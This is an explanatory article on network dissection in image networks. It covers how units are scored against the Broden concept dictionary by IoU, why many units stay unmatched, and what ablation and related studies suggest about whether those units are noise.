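# Neural network units that match no concept in a predefined dictionary

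## How units are matched to concepts, and what a failed match is

Network dissection attaches human labels to the internal units of a neural network that processes images. It takes one unit at a time, finds the image regions that activate it most strongly, and compares them with regions that people have already labelled "tree", "wheel", "striped" and so on. A unit whose regions overlap enough with those for one label counts as a detector for that concept. A unit whose regions overlap too little with those for every label stays unmatched, and such units are common. MIT CSAIL, the computer science laboratory where the method began, published scores for one layer of 256 units, of which 99 matched a concept and 157 did not. It is an open question what the 157 units respond to, because a match can fail for reasons as different as a badly chosen cut-off and a pattern that people have no word for.

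### Units and the hope of reading them

Each layer of a convolutional network has a set of small filters. The network slides every filter across the image, or across the previous layer's output, and computes one number at each position. A filter together with its outputs is called a unit, and the grid of numbers it produces for one image is its activation map. For example, the last of VGG-16's 13 convolutional layers has 512 units, each of which turns an image of 224 × 224 pixels into a map of 14 × 14 numbers. A high number means that the unit responds strongly to something in that part of the image. Nobody chooses in advance what each unit will respond to, because training adjusts the filters only to make the network's final answers ("kitchen", "ski resort") correct.

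Several groups had found single units that seemed to stand for nameable things. In *Network Dissection*, the paper that introduced the method, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) point to a unit for table lamps in a network that classifies places, one for bicycle wheels in a network that classifies objects, and one for people in a network that generates video. Nobody had designed these networks to separate such things. If most units were like these, a person could learn how a network works by reading a list of its units. A representation whose variables line up with separate, meaningful factors of the problem is called disentangled. In a blog post also titled *Network Dissection*, Bau (2017) tied the work to a larger worry about whether people can keep understanding and controlling ever more complex systems.

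Bau, Zhou and colleagues did not expect every unit to match a concept. They assumed that inner layers would spread some of their information over many units, and they knew of earlier findings that a concept often aligns with a combination of several units. Their project page, also called *Network Dissection*, describes the interpretable units found so far as "just a hint" that networks are not wholly opaque. The philosopher Timo Freiesleben thinks that others in the field have been less careful. His *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) describes a widespread story in which networks that do human tasks must have acquired human concepts and must store them in individual units. He grants that networks may learn both human and non-human concepts, but finds the evidence for storage in single units very weak. On his view, an unmatched unit is not surprising,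 and it looks like a failure only to someone who expected each unit to represent one nameable concept.

### Broden

The comparison requires many labelled examples. Bau and colleagues built the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset (Broden) by merging five existing image collections and adding colour names. In a conference talk on the paper, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) reported that it contained 63,305 images and 1,197 visual concepts. The concepts fall into six categories.

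| Category | Classes | Average number of images per class | Source | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 | ADE | cockpit |
| Object | 584 | 491 | ADE, Pascal-Context | tree |
| Part | 234 | 854 | ADE, Pascal-Part | wheel |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 | OpenSurfaces | food |
| Texture | 47 | 140 | Describable Textures Dataset | chequered |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 | computed from the pixels | red |

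The class counts add up to 1,376, not 1,197, probably because some words occur in more than one category. For example, "skyscraper" is both an object and a scene.

Annotators labeled most of the examples pixel by pixel, but scenes and textures have one label for the whole image. When merging the collections, the team required every class to correspond to an English word, or sometimes a short phrase such as "pool table". They combined synonyms, ignored positional words such as "left" and "top", excluded 29 overly general terms such as "machine" for a car, and dropped any label with fewer than ten image samples. One pixel can have several labels. For example, a black pixel that the Pascal-Part collection assigns to a cat's left front leg counts in Broden as "cat", "leg" and "black". The dictionary is broad, but it includes only things that have a short English name and that the makers of one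 of these collections had a reason to label.

### From activations to a score

Dissection starts by running every Broden image through the network and recording each unit's activation map. This requires no further training.

The program then marks each position in a map as active or inactive. Each unit has its own threshold T, set so that its activation *a* exceeds T at only 0.5% of all positions across all images, or P(*a* > T) = 0.005. For a 14 × 14 map and 63,305 images, about 62,000 of the 12.4 million positions are active. That averages about one per image, but a selective unit will have many in a few images and none in most. Because the threshold is relative, even a unit with no clear preference has a top 0.5% of positions, and the method scores them as it would any other unit's.

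Since the map is far coarser than the photograph, the program enlarges it to the size of the annotations by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the values between neighbouring grid points with weighted averages. It anchors each original value at the centre of the image patch on which that value depends. The pixels whose interpolated value reaches T form the active region M. For each concept, the annotations supply a second region L, the pixels that carry the concept's label. The score of unit *k* for concept *c* is the intersection over union, or IoU:

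IoU(*k*, *c*) = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

The bars count pixels, and the sums run over the images. The score is 0 if the two regions never overlap and 1 if they always coincide. The program adds up pixels over the whole data set before dividing, instead of averaging the scores of individual images. It skips images that have no label of the concept's category, because the labels on a photograph from the texture collection, for example, don't show whether it contains a lamp.

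For example, suppose a data set has three images, A, B and C, each 100 × 100 pixels and each with some object labels. A unit's top 0.5% is then 150 of the 30,000 pixels, ignoring small distortions from the enlargement. Annotators have marked 260 lamp pixels in A, 140 in B and none in C. The unit is active on 90 pixels in A, 40 of them on the lamp, on 45 pixels in B, 20 of them on the lamp, and on 15 pixels in C. The intersection is 40 + 20 = 60 pixels and the union is 150 + 400 − 60 = 490 pixels, so the IoU for "lamp" is 60/490, or about 0.12. The 15 active pixels in C lower the score. If C had come from the texture collection and had no object labels, the program would have left those pixels out, and the score would have been 60/475, or about 0.13. If the same images also contain 500 pixels labelled "bed" and the unit is active on 20 of them, its score for "bed" is 20/(150 + 500 − 20), or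 about 0.03.

Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector for a concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04, so the imaginary unit is a lamp detector but not a bed detector. A unit that exceeds the threshold for several concepts gets only the label with the highest score, and one that doesn't exceed it for any concept is unmatched.

The 0.04 threshold has no derivation. Bau and colleagues defend it on the grounds that other thresholds change the number of detectors in every network but leave the ranking of the networks stable. That is enough for comparing networks, which was their purpose, but it does not help determine whether a particular unit has a meaning. Freiesleben calls the threshold surprisingly low and objects that even the best units shown reach only about 0.3. The highest score among the sample units on the project page is 0.293, for a unit in ResNet, a much deeper network.

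However, a unit with a low IoU can still detect a concept well. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit in VGG-16 that scores only 0.09 for "airplane". Applying a single cut-off to the unit's peak activation separated airplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The test images came from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs that the network had never seen. The unit's IoU is low because its activation traces the airplane's outline poorly, even though it is a good indicator that an airplane is present.

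### Why unique detectors do not give the number of unmatched units

The main number reported in this literature is the count of unique detectors, the number of different concepts that at least one unit in a layer matches. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, the longer journal version, prefer this count because it better reflects the diversity and coverage of the concepts in a network. It is a poor measure of how many units failed to match a concept, because any number of units can share a label.

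Layers that detect similar numbers of distinct concepts can have very different shares of matched units, because several units can match the same concept. MIT CSAIL found 20 distinct concepts in a layer of 384 units very early in training, and 21 in a layer of 256 units from a network that had learned to predict sounds from video frames. But 166 units (43%) had matched in the first layer, several of them to grass, compared with 48 (19%) in the second. The number of concepts and the number of matched units can also change at different rates during training. In an early snapshot of the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image network from 2012, MIT CSAIL counted 88 matched units and 29 concepts. In a later snapshot it counted 102 matched units and 64 concepts, so the number of concepts had more than doubled while the number of unmatched units had fallen only from 168 to 154.

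The number of units that match a concept is easy to confuse with the number of different concepts they match. Freiesleben writes that even in ResNet only a small fraction of units has an IoU above 0.04 with some concept. But in *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, Zhou, Bau and Torralba report that 858 of a layer's 2,048 units matched an object in a ResNet trained on ImageNet, and 774 did in one trained on Places, a collection of scene photographs. That is about 40% of the units, before counting matches to parts or textures. The 858 units covered only 75 different objects and the 774 covered 84, so the number of different objects is about 4% of the number of units. Zhou and colleagues plot this smaller ratio in the journal version as the "ratio of unique detectors", and it may be the source of the mistake.

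### VGG-16 and the 2020 version of the method

In 2020 Bau and colleagues replaced the human annotations with a segmentation network, a model that marks which pixels of an image show which concept. They did this so that they could test a network on the images from its own training and dissect networks that generate images, for which no hand-labelled data exist (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020, project page for *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Network*). They also raised the share of active positions from 0.5% to 1% and kept the cut-off of 0.04.

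The new dictionary has 1,825 concepts, compared with Broden's 1,197. Most of the added concepts are halves of objects. To catch units that specialise in part of an object, the team split each of the 335 object classes into top, bottom, left and right halves, which would account for 1,340 of the 1,452 parts. The dictionary also has 25 materials and 11 colours, but it leaves out the scenes and textures that Broden included. The segmentation model used as the reference also makes mistakes. Its average IoU is 23.4% on objects, 28.8% on parts and 54.2% on materials, so a unit's score can fall because the model mislabelled something the unit detected correctly.

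With this version, Bau and colleagues found that the 512 units of VGG-16's last convolutional layer match 93 concepts: 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Each unit carries one label, so at least 93 units matched and at most 419 failed. The true number of failures is lower than 419 because several concepts, including "airplane" and "head", have more than one unit, but the concept counts aren't enough to work out the exact number.

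MIT CSAIL lists the best label and score under the 2017 procedure for every unit in a comparable layer, the last convolutional layer of AlexNet trained on Places. Of the 256 units, 99 match a concept and 157 (61%) do not. The 99 units cover 61 concepts: 51 units detect objects, 36 textures, 5 scenes, 4 parts, 2 materials and 1 a colour. AlexNet is smaller and older than VGG-16, so the 61% is not an estimate for the VGG layer. The number of matches also depends on the dictionary. Forty-one of the 99 matched units have texture or scene labels, which the 2020 list no longer contains, so under that list they would have to match some other concept.

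In the same list, each of the 157 unmatched units also has a best label, but its score is below the threshold. Unit 159 falls just short of counting as a waterfall detector, and unit 125, which ranks last, has the label "wood" with a score of 0.01. The scores round to 0.04 for 10 of these units, 0.03 for 62, 0.02 for 65 and 0.01 for 20. Fourteen matched units also have scores that round to 0.04, so there is no gap at the threshold. A threshold of 0.025 would have raised the number of matched units from 99 to 171, and one of 0.045 would have lowered it to 85.

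A failed match therefore means only that, on the images tested, no concept in the dictionary overlapped the unit's most active region by more than 4% of their combined area. A successful match does not fully establish what a unit responds to either. One GoogLeNet unit scores 0.144, well above the 0.04 cutoff, but Bau and colleagues note that it responds to white ellipsoids as well as to jets.

### Readings of an unmatched unit

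A unit with a real preference for a listed concept may fail to match it because of how the scoring method draws and compares regions. The unit may be noise, with no consistent preference or none that affects the network's answers. The network may keep its concepts in combinations of units rather than single units, although random combinations of AlexNet's units match far fewer concepts than the individual units do. The unit may respond to a logical combination of listed concepts, such as either of two objects, or one object only where another is absent. It may be polysemantic, responding to several things that people judge unrelated, perhaps because the layer represents more features than it has units. It may detect something that people recognise at once but that Broden omits. Bau and colleagues raised this possibility, and it is more plausible because human raters accepted a description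 for 194 of the 256 units in an AlexNet layer of this kind. Or the unit may respond reliably to a pattern that the network uses but people have no concept for.

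## Low scores that come from the scoring rule

A unit can pick out a listed concept without error and still fail to match it. The IoU compares the unit's active region with the concept's region, and the method fixes the active region at about 0.5% of the pixels for every unit. The concept's area depends only on what the photographs show. If one area is much larger than the other, the score must be low.

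### A ceiling set by the concept's size

Let *p* be the share of pixels that carry the concept's label. A perfect detector is a unit that responds more strongly to every pixel of the concept than to any pixel outside it. If *p* is larger than 0.5%, the detector's active region lies wholly inside the concept, so the intersection is the active region, the union is the concept, and the IoU is 0.005/*p*. If *p* is smaller than 0.5%, the concept lies wholly inside the active region, and the IoU is *p*/0.005. No unit can score higher, because the intersection of two regions is at most as large as the smaller region and their union is at least as large as the larger one.

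| Share of pixels the concept covers | Highest possible IoU |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.02 |
| 0.02% | 0.04 |
| 0.1% | 0.20 |
| 0.5% | 1.00 |
| 2% | 0.25 |
| 5% | 0.10 |
| 12.5% | 0.04 |
| 25% | 0.02 |

With a cut-off of 0.04, a perfect detector fails if its concept covers more than about 12.5% of the pixels or less than about 0.02%. Broden gives every pixel one of eleven colour names, so the average colour covers about 9.1% of the pixels. A perfect detector for a colour that common would score at most 0.055, just above the cut-off.

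The calculation is idealised because the 0.5% holds over all the images, while the score is computed only on images with labels of the concept's category. If a unit is active on 1% of the pixels in those images, the upper limit rises to 25%, and if it is active on 0.1%, the limit falls to 2.5%. The restriction can also raise the limit for a rare concept. Broden's 468 scenes have 38 images each on average, or about 17,800 in all. A scene with only ten images, the minimum for inclusion, makes up 0.016% of the whole data set but 0.056% of the scene images. If the unit is active on 0.5% of the pixels in either set, the upper limit is 3% over the whole data set and 11% over the scene images.

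The ceiling also weakens one argument against single-unit concepts. Freiesleben argues that units said to represent a concept often correlate only weakly with it, and cites low IoU values as part of the evidence. But a score of 0.05 is close to the maximum for a colour that covers 9% of the pixels, and poor for an object that covers 0.5%. Dividing each score by its ceiling would separate the two cases.

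### What the top 0.5% leaves out

Zhou and colleagues tried other active shares, from 0.25% to 4%, on the last convolutional layer of AlexNet. Fewer objects appeared among the labels at smaller shares, while more units received labels for colours, textures and large regions at larger ones. One unit responded selectively to paintings and another to horses, yet at a loose threshold the best label for both was the colour brown. The team kept 0.5% because it brings out such specific preferences. The area bound predicts part of the shift towards colours, since the ceiling for an average colour is 0.44 at an active share of 4%, compared with 0.055 at 0.5%.

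Size may not be the whole explanation. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) saw the same drift in 100 units. They noted that a wider range favours colours and penalises objects even though the two have similar average areas. This is weak evidence against size if the averages are per labelled region, because a colour occurs in nearly every image and an object in few, so their shares of the data set would still differ greatly. They also found that equally wide bands at the top and bottom of the activation range produced different kinds of label, which is harder to explain by size. They conclude that a unit recognises different concepts at different strengths of activation.

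Their method covers the whole range of activations. It uses a clustering algorithm to sort each unit's non-zero activations into five bands, from weakest to strongest, then searches for the logical formula of up to three concepts that best overlaps each band. They applied it to the last layer of ResNet18, a small residual network, trained on scene photographs. The average IoU fell steadily from 0.27 in the weakest band to 0.09 in the strongest, compared with 0.05 for ordinary network dissection.

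The high score in the weakest activation band means little. In 93% of the 128 units sampled, that band received what the researchers call an unspecialised label, typically a union of colours such as "black OR blue OR grey". The share was 37% in the second band, 1% in the third and zero in the top two. Untrained networks received such labels in every band. The third and fourth bands, which network dissection ignores, are therefore the interesting ones. They had specific labels, with average scores of 0.12 and 0.10. In one unit, the labels in every band had to do with streets, in more specific settings as the activation rose. Another unit's bands matched windmills, closets and amusement parks. The researchers judged that about 85% of the units had unrelated labels somewhere in their range, though they call this judgement subjective.

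The choice of the top 0.5% matters even more in layers that allow negative activations. Many networks pass each layer's output through a function called ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, but the tested DenseNet layer does not. In that layer, 95% of the middle bands, which hold values around zero, had unspecialised labels, compared with only 5% of the lowest bands, which hold the most negative values. If a unit in such a layer marks a concept with strongly negative values, network dissection cannot find it.

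The network also uses the weaker activations. Masking the top 0.5% changed 12.9% of ResNet18's predictions, and masking any one of the five bands changed between 9.7% and 13.8% of them. The lower bands probably contain many more positions, so each weak activation presumably matters less than a strong one. A formula that fits a middle band well also doesn't prove that an unmatched unit has one clear concept there, because a formula of three concepts can fit almost any region better than one concept can.

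### Coarse maps and missing images

In a 14 × 14 map of a 224 × 224 image, each position stands for a square of 16 × 16 pixels. Suppose the active region is one such square and the object fills another of the same size, 4 pixels away both horizontally and vertically. The two squares share 144 of the 368 pixels they cover together, so the IoU is 0.39 although the unit has detected the object. If the object is instead 8 × 8 pixels and lies in the middle of the active square, the IoU is 0.25. Zhou and colleagues list misalignment by a few pixels among the possible biases of their method, since a unit's response need not be centred on the image patch that determines it. Misalignment lowers the IoU less for large concepts, because a region well inside a wall or a sky stays inside when it moves a little.

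Errors in the annotations seem to matter less on average. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, scored 512 ResNet18 units against three sets of masks: one drawn by people, one by a segmentation model with a fixed list of classes, and one by a model that accepts any class name. For the strongest band of activations, the average IoU was 0.070, 0.065 and 0.079 respectively. An individual unit may still gain or lose a match when the masks change.

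The choice of images can distort the score more. If the images don't contain what the unit learned to detect, its top 0.5% of activations are weaker responses to other things, and the score is based on those. A unit can also score poorly because it is more specific than the label. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a unit for the legs of wooden stools, which would score poorly on "chair" because most chair pixels lie elsewhere.

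Even with suitable images, the score is an estimate from a sample. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derived limits on how far a measured score may be from the true one. For IoU, the limit depends only on the examples in the union, where the unit is active or the concept is present. As a simplification of the pixel-by-pixel score, suppose each Broden image counts as one example. A unit active on 0.5% of the images and an object that appears in 491 images, the average, then have a union of about 780 images at the cut-off IoU of 0.04. If the limit has to hold with 95% confidence for all 1,197 concepts at once, the formula allows an error of about 0.08, twice the cut-off. This is a worst case, but even the ordinary sampling error for a single concept, about 0.014 in either direction, is enough for a unit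 with a true score of 0.03 to be counted as a match.

Yan and colleagues also drew 100 random resamples of the test images and relabelled the units of a ResNet-50 on each. Network dissection gave more stable labels than CLIP-Dissect, which scores units with a model trained on images and their captions. Yan and colleagues suggest that this is because network dissection uses location. However, the resamples all come from the same pool of images, so a stable label may still be wrong if the pool lacks the unit's preferred subject. The error limits have the same weakness, because they assume that the test images are a random sample of the images of interest.

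### Why stable rankings do not settle single cases

Zhou and colleagues defend the 0.04 cut-off on the grounds that the ranking of networks is stable, but a ranking can be stable even when many units are misclassified. The area bound applies to a concept in any network, so a perfect detector for something that covers 20% of the pixels fails in both AlexNet and ResNet. Such errors lower every network's count and can leave the ranking unchanged. In the AlexNet layer whose scores MIT CSAIL published, a third of the units match a concept at a cut-off of 0.025 but not at 0.045, yet AlexNet may rank last at both.

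This defence also applies only to the IoU cut-off. Changing the other threshold, the 0.5% that defines the active region, changes the labels themselves, as when the painting and horse units both became "brown".

### When the top images look right

A low score can also be accurate for a unit that looks convincing. For several concepts, Zhou and colleagues compared AlexNet's best single unit with the best of a set of random weighted combinations of units. The images that most strongly activated the best combination for "head" looked highly consistent, but its IoU over the whole data set was lower than the single unit's. A few top images don't show whether a detector misses most heads or responds almost as strongly to other things.

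*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows that asking people whether a description fits a unit's top images measures only recall, the share of strongly activating images that contain the concept. Suppose a unit responds to the dogs and the cat in a set of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. "Pet" and "animal" both have a recall of 1, but the IoU is 1 for "pet" and 0.5 for "animal", which is too broad. In the network dissection work, people also rated AlexNet's units by looking at top image patches. This easier test may partly explain why they accepted descriptions for many more units than the method matched.

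Oikarinen and colleagues then tested 18 metrics for scoring descriptions of units. In one test they deleted half of a correct concept's labels at random, which makes the concept too narrow. In the other they added random labels until the concept was twice as large, which makes it too broad. A sound metric should give a lower score in both cases. IoU did so for 93.6% of the units in the first test and 99.8% in the second. IoU and correlation were among the five metrics that passed. Recall never fell when they added labels. Most failures involved rare concepts, for which some metrics barely change however wrong the label is.

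IoU did less well on units whose function is known, such as those in the final layer, each of which stands for one class. The researchers tested how reliably each metric scored correct descriptions above incorrect ones. Correlation reached 0.877 and IoU 0.814, where 1 is perfect. They attribute the difference to the information lost in reducing activations to "active" or "inactive", and to the difficulty of finding one threshold that suits every unit. They had also tuned the threshold for each setting on a small group of units, whereas network dissection uses 0.5% everywhere. Passing these tests makes IoU a reasonable way to choose between labels, but doesn't support using 0.04 as the score below which a unit has no label.

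Correlation uses the whole range of activations, so a fixed active share doesn't cap the score, but it needs a judgement about every image. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost at about $600 for one description of one unit, with three raters per image. Its raters gave the wrong answer 13% of the time, even for clear concepts such as "lizard". At that rate, if a concept occurs in 100 of 10,000 images, raters would report it in about 1,290 images that lack it and 87 that contain it. Choosing the most informative images and combining the ratings statistically cut the cost about 150-fold.

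Work from 2026 only partly addresses these criticisms. *LINE* (2026), which introduces a new labelling method, describes a benchmark that generates images of a concept and compares a unit's responses to them with its responses to ordinary photographs. Its two metrics are the chance that a generated image activates the unit more than a photograph does, and the difference in average activation between the two sets of images. Both metrics failed the test with deleted labels, so they can favour descriptions that are too narrow. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) acknowledges that a high average activation does not show that a unit is specific to the label, and also reports a correlation over real images.

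*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) notes that comparing descriptions with class labels works for units in the final layer, where the right answers are known, but not for units in the layer before it. The units that network dissection leaves unmatched are also in hidden layers, so nobody has a list of correct answers to test a better cut-off against.

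## Whether unmatched units are noise

Some hidden units may have no correct label. If an unmatched unit is noise, its low score is accurate. But "noise" can mean three things, and each implies different behaviour in the unit.

### Dead, unstable and unused units

A dead unit gives the same output for every image, usually zero. This can happen when training leaves a filter with weights that make ReLU output zero for every image. A dead unit has no preferred images, and removing it changes nothing.

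An unstable unit responds more strongly to some images than to others, but the pattern is accidental. A trained network normally computes the same activations for the same image every time, but the unit's best label would change with a new set of test images or a little more training. The images that activate it most strongly should look like an arbitrary collection, and removing it should reduce accuracy on an arbitrary set of classes, or on none.

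An unused unit responds consistently to some pattern, but later layers do not use its output. The images that activate it most may look coherent, and it may even match a concept. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, between the information a layer contains and the information later computation uses. To identify an unused unit, a researcher has to show that removing it leaves the network's answers unchanged, whichever other units are already missing.

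A unit that responds to noise is different from a unit whose responses are noisy. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) retell an example of a unit that responds most strongly to images of random static. Such a unit would respond reliably, but it would probably go unmatched because Broden doesn't list things like static.

The published scores show that, in at least one layer, none of the unmatched units are dead. In MIT CSAIL's list for AlexNet, all 157 unmatched units have scores of at least 0.01 after rounding, whereas an unmatched dead unit would score 0. A dead unit's output is constant, so its threshold T equals that output. If only pixels above T count as active, the active region is empty and every score is 0. If pixels equal to T also count, as in the 2017 formula, the active region covers the whole data set. The score for the most common of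 the eleven colours is then at least 1/11, or about 0.09, and the dead unit counts as matched.

The evidence on unstable units is less direct. In the journal version of network dissection, Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, continued its training on Places, and compared the labels of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer before and after. The label stayed the same for 139 units. Of the 117 that changed, 47 switched to a concept with a similar shape, 31 to one with a similar texture, 18 to one with similar colours and 13 to a similar type of object. For example, a unit for white dogs became a unit for waterfalls. Only 8 changed without a clear pattern. These counts cover the whole layer, so they probably include many units below the 0.04 cut-off. If the preferences of those units were accidental, more than 8 should have changed arbitrarily. But the categories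 of similarity are loose, and some continuity is likely whenever training resumes from the same weights. A stricter test would check whether the same units recur in networks trained separately.

### What an untrained network scores

An untrained network is the natural baseline. Bau, Zhou and colleagues dissected an AlexNet with random weights, but they show its number of unique detectors only in a plot. They also report that object and part detectors begin to emerge during training on Places after about 10,000 steps of 256 images each. That is about 2.6 million images, or slightly more than one pass through the training set.

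Even a random filter responds more to some colours and edges than to others, which fits the vague colour labels that La Rosa and colleagues found in untrained networks. More specific preferences seem to require training. In *Category-selectivity in ANNs differs systematically from human fMRI responses*, Dipani and Murty (2026) used images from a standard brain-scanning test to search 35 networks for units that prefer categories such as faces, scenes, bodies or words. They found robust examples in all the trained networks but not in the untrained ones.

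The share of unmatched units is a poor measure of learning. In MIT CSAIL's snapshots of one AlexNet layer during training, the number of matched concepts more than doubled while the number of unmatched units barely fell. The roughly 150 units that remained unmatched either learned nothing useful or learned things that the Broden scores don't capture. Removing units can help determine which.

### Ablation experiments from 2018 to 2020

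Freiesleben objects that network dissection does not show whether a unit plays the role its label suggests, because the method includes no test of what the network does without the unit. The usual test is ablation, which sets the unit's output to zero.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, removed units one at a time from three networks: a small one for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet. They compared the damage with each unit's class selectivity:

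selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's highest average activation for any class, and μ_rest is its average across all the other classes. A unit with averages of 3 and 1 scores 0.5, and one that responds to a single class scores 1. Removing more selective units did not do more damage. The rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095 in the digit network. It was −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 network, where removing more selective units tended to do less damage, although most of that effect came from the early layers. The later layers showed no relationship.

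This weakens the inference that unmatched units are useless, but only by analogy, because class selectivity is not the same as matching a concept. For example, a tree detector that responds to forests, parks and gardens has low class selectivity but may have a high IoU. Morcos and colleagues warn that they did not measure selectivity for features. Their index also gives dead units a selectivity of 0. Removing a dead unit has no effect on the network, so any such units would have pushed the correlation upwards, and the unselective live units may have mattered even more than one would conclude from the figures.

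They also found that networks that generalise well tolerate the removal of units better. Of 200 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the five with the lowest generalisation error were more robust than the five with the highest. So a small drop in accuracy after removing a unit is normal in a good network, and weak evidence that the unit does nothing.

Removing a unit can also greatly reduce accuracy on a few classes while barely changing overall accuracy. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) measured accuracy on each class separately in AlexNet and ResNet18. Removing an AlexNet unit that responds to beds lowered accuracy over 365 kinds of place only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered it by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. No single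 unit's removal from AlexNet's last convolutional layer reduced overall accuracy by as much as 1 point, but for more than half of the units, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. As a control, the study removed random combinations of units, which caused a smaller drop in the worst-affected class.

Zhou and colleagues then compared the damage with each unit's best IoU. Damage to a single class tended to be greater for units with higher scores, while the loss of overall accuracy tended to be greater for units with lower scores. The differences in overall accuracy are tiny, but they are the opposite of what we would expect if unmatched units were noise, since the worst-matched units should then cause the smallest loss.

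They trained a simple classifier to predict which class a unit's removal would harm most, using the unit's scores for all the Broden concepts. It was right for 38.67% of the units in two networks not used in training, compared with 0.27% for guessing. This is weak evidence about unmatched units, because about 39% of the units in such a layer match a concept, and the classifier could have reached this accuracy on those units alone.

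In 2020, Bau and colleagues removed sets of units from VGG-16's last convolutional layer, after ranking its 512 units by how much removing each one reduced the network's accuracy at telling a given class from all the others. Guessing gives 50% on this test. For "ski resort", the four most important units responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Units removed | Accuracy on "ski resort" (guessing: 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 classes (guessing: 0.27%) |
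|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important for "ski resort" | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important for "ski resort" | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important for "ski resort" | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The other classes behaved similarly. Removing the 492 least important units for a class, 96% of the layer, reduced accuracy on that class by 3.6 points on average. The last column shows that the same units are essential for the other classes, so the units that matter little for ski resorts are not useless to the network.

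However, the experiment doesn't isolate the unmatched units. At least 93 units in this layer match a concept, so at least 73 of the 492 removed units were matched, and they may have caused much of the collapse. A direct test would remove all the unmatched units at once and compare the damage with that from removing the same number of random units. None of the three studies describes such a test.

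### Do poorly matched units matter more or less?

Bau and colleagues also found that units important to many classes match concepts better than units important to one class or none. This seems to contradict the 2018 finding that removing poorly matched units lowers overall accuracy more, since removing a unit that matters to many classes should have the larger effect on overall accuracy.

Bau and colleagues measure a unit's importance by counting the classes for which it is among the four most damaging units to remove. The other study uses overall accuracy, which adds up small losses in every class and subtracts any gains. Suppose that removing unit A lowers the accuracy on 8 classes by 10 points each and raises it on 100 others by half a point. The net loss is (80 − 50)/365, or about 0.08 points. Suppose also that removing unit B lowers the accuracy on all 365 classes by 0.3 points. Unit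 A is important to eight classes by the 2020 count and unit B may be important to none, yet removing B lowers overall accuracy by more than three times as much.

Such gains occurred in the 2018 experiments, where a few classes improved slightly whenever a unit was removed. Zhou and colleagues also concluded that concept-aligned units spread their contribution over many classes, which agrees with the later result. The remaining difference could come from the networks (AlexNet and VGG-16), the concept dictionaries or the two-way test. If the reconciliation is right, many unmatched units resemble unit B and contribute a little to almost every class. Others probably matter to no class and may be noise.

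Changes in training can also reduce the number of matched units with little or no loss of accuracy. Batch normalisation, a technique that rescales a layer's activations during training, greatly reduced the number of detectors in Bau, Zhou and colleagues' AlexNet, while its accuracy rose slightly, from 50.0% to 50.5%. Zhou and colleagues switched off a random half of the units in the last convolutional layer at each training step. The number of matched units fell sharply and removing any single unit did less damage, but the network lost only 2% in accuracy. The information about each class had spread over many units, so the network relied mostly on unmatched ones.

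### Why removing one unit can mislead

Ablation can also mislead, because a unit can be important even if removing it does nothing. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, point out that several units may carry the same information. Removing one has little effect if the others still supply that information, so a researcher may wrongly conclude that it is unimportant. They blame this for some of the conflicting results in the field. In one study they review, removing single units suggested that selectivity didn't matter, while removing many together suggested that it helped. They add that ablation tests only a network trained with the unit present, so it can't show whether the network needed to learn such a unit.

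They instead changed the training, adding a term to the objective that rewards or penalises class selectivity in all units. Penalising it raised the accuracy of a ResNet18 by over 2% on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. In a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, they cut average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without losing accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of about 2%. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network. Penalising selectivity also reduced it in combinations of units, even those chosen to be most selective, so the network had not simply moved it there. A network can therefore classify accurately using units without a strong preference for any class, though the experiment did not measure whether units matched concepts.

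Redundancy is also different from being dispensable. In *Frivolous Units*, Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019) call a unit prunable if removing it barely changes the output, and redundant if its activity is a weighted sum of the activities of other units. Suppose two units always have the same activation *u*, and the next layer needs 2*u*. With weights of 2 and 0, the second unit is both redundant and prunable. With weights of 51 and −49, the sum is still 2*u*, but removing the second unit leaves 51*u*, so that unit is redundant but not prunable. An unused unit, which has a weight of 0 and activity that is not a weighted sum of other units' activities, is prunable but not redundant.

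Casper and colleagues found that the number of prunable units in ResNet18 and Inception-v3 grew much faster than network width. Bau, Zhou and colleagues found more concepts when they widened AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units, but few additional ones when they widened it further to 1,024 and 2,048. Unmatched units are therefore more plausibly noise in a layer of 2,048 units than in one of 256, although neither team checked whether the prunable units were the unmatched ones.

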